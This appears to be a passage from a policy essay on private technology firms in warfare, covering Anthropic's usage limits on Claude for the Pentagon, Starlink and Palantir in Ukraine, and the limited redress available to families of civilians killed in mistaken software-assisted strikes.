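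If a company says before signing a contract that it will not sell a product for a certain use, the government can go elsewhere. Cutting off a service during an operation is far more dangerous, because troops may have nothing to replace it with. Anthropic set its limits in its contract terms, but the appeals court's majority was concerned about something closer to a cutoff. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. That is true of every supplier of such models, so buying from several protects the Pentagon better than a promise from one. The case for leaving these limits to elected officials would be stronger if the public could read the limits.

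Ukraine has had to rely on private companies throughout a war for its survival. Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025), in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, count at least 18 American technology companies that were directly supporting Ukraine's civilian needs or war effort by February 2024. SpaceX's Starlink satellites carried military communications, and Palantir has claimed that its software drives most of Ukraine's targeting, though little independent evidence supports this. In 2023 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said he had refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to the Crimean port of Sevastopol for an attack on Russian ships, a decision that a government would normally make.

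Bienvenue and colleagues also worry that opaque company software increasingly influences decisions about civilian deaths without direct state oversight. Ukraine has reduced its dependence on such software by building Delta, a digital map and battle-management system that most of its forces now use. A state that owns its software can inspect it after a strike goes wrong without asking a supplier. But if the state controls all the records, it can also hide them, so ownership alone would not help a Ukrainian or Russian family find out what happened.

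### What can the civilians obtain?

The driver's surviving relatives would probably want the attacker to admit that the driver was not a fighter, explain how the mistake happened and pay for what they lost, but they may get none of these.

Armed forces seldom pay for a death they do not accept they caused, so the relatives first need the attacker to acknowledge it. They can report the date, place and names, but they cannot see the score or learn whether software was involved. The attacker may check their claim against the same file that led to the strike. If the driver is still listed there as a fighter, the military may record a successful attack on one fighter and, at most, three civilian deaths. A fair review would need evidence from outside the file, such as his work records or an interview with the cousin who gave him the phone. The United States rejected the claim of the man who lost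 an arm near Barisha and opened a second review only after journalists investigated.

An inquiry can establish more than a payment would, but the family usually has no right to take part in it or read the result. United Nations investigators and human rights groups can interview survivors and publish their findings, but they cannot force a military to hand over its logs.

Payments to victims are usually voluntary. American and Israeli law both exclude most claims for damage in combat. The US defence act for fiscal 2020 authorised up to $3 million a year for payments to civilians harmed by US operations, without an admission of fault. After the Kunduz hospital attack, the United States gave families $6,000 for each person killed. That was about a fortieth of the average it paid for each Iranian killed on the airliner, a case Iran had taken to an international court.

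A mistaken machine-supported strike also calls for correcting the data, which compensation alone does not do. If the files still list the driver as a fighter, the software may raise the scores of the people who called him most often, likely starting with his relatives.
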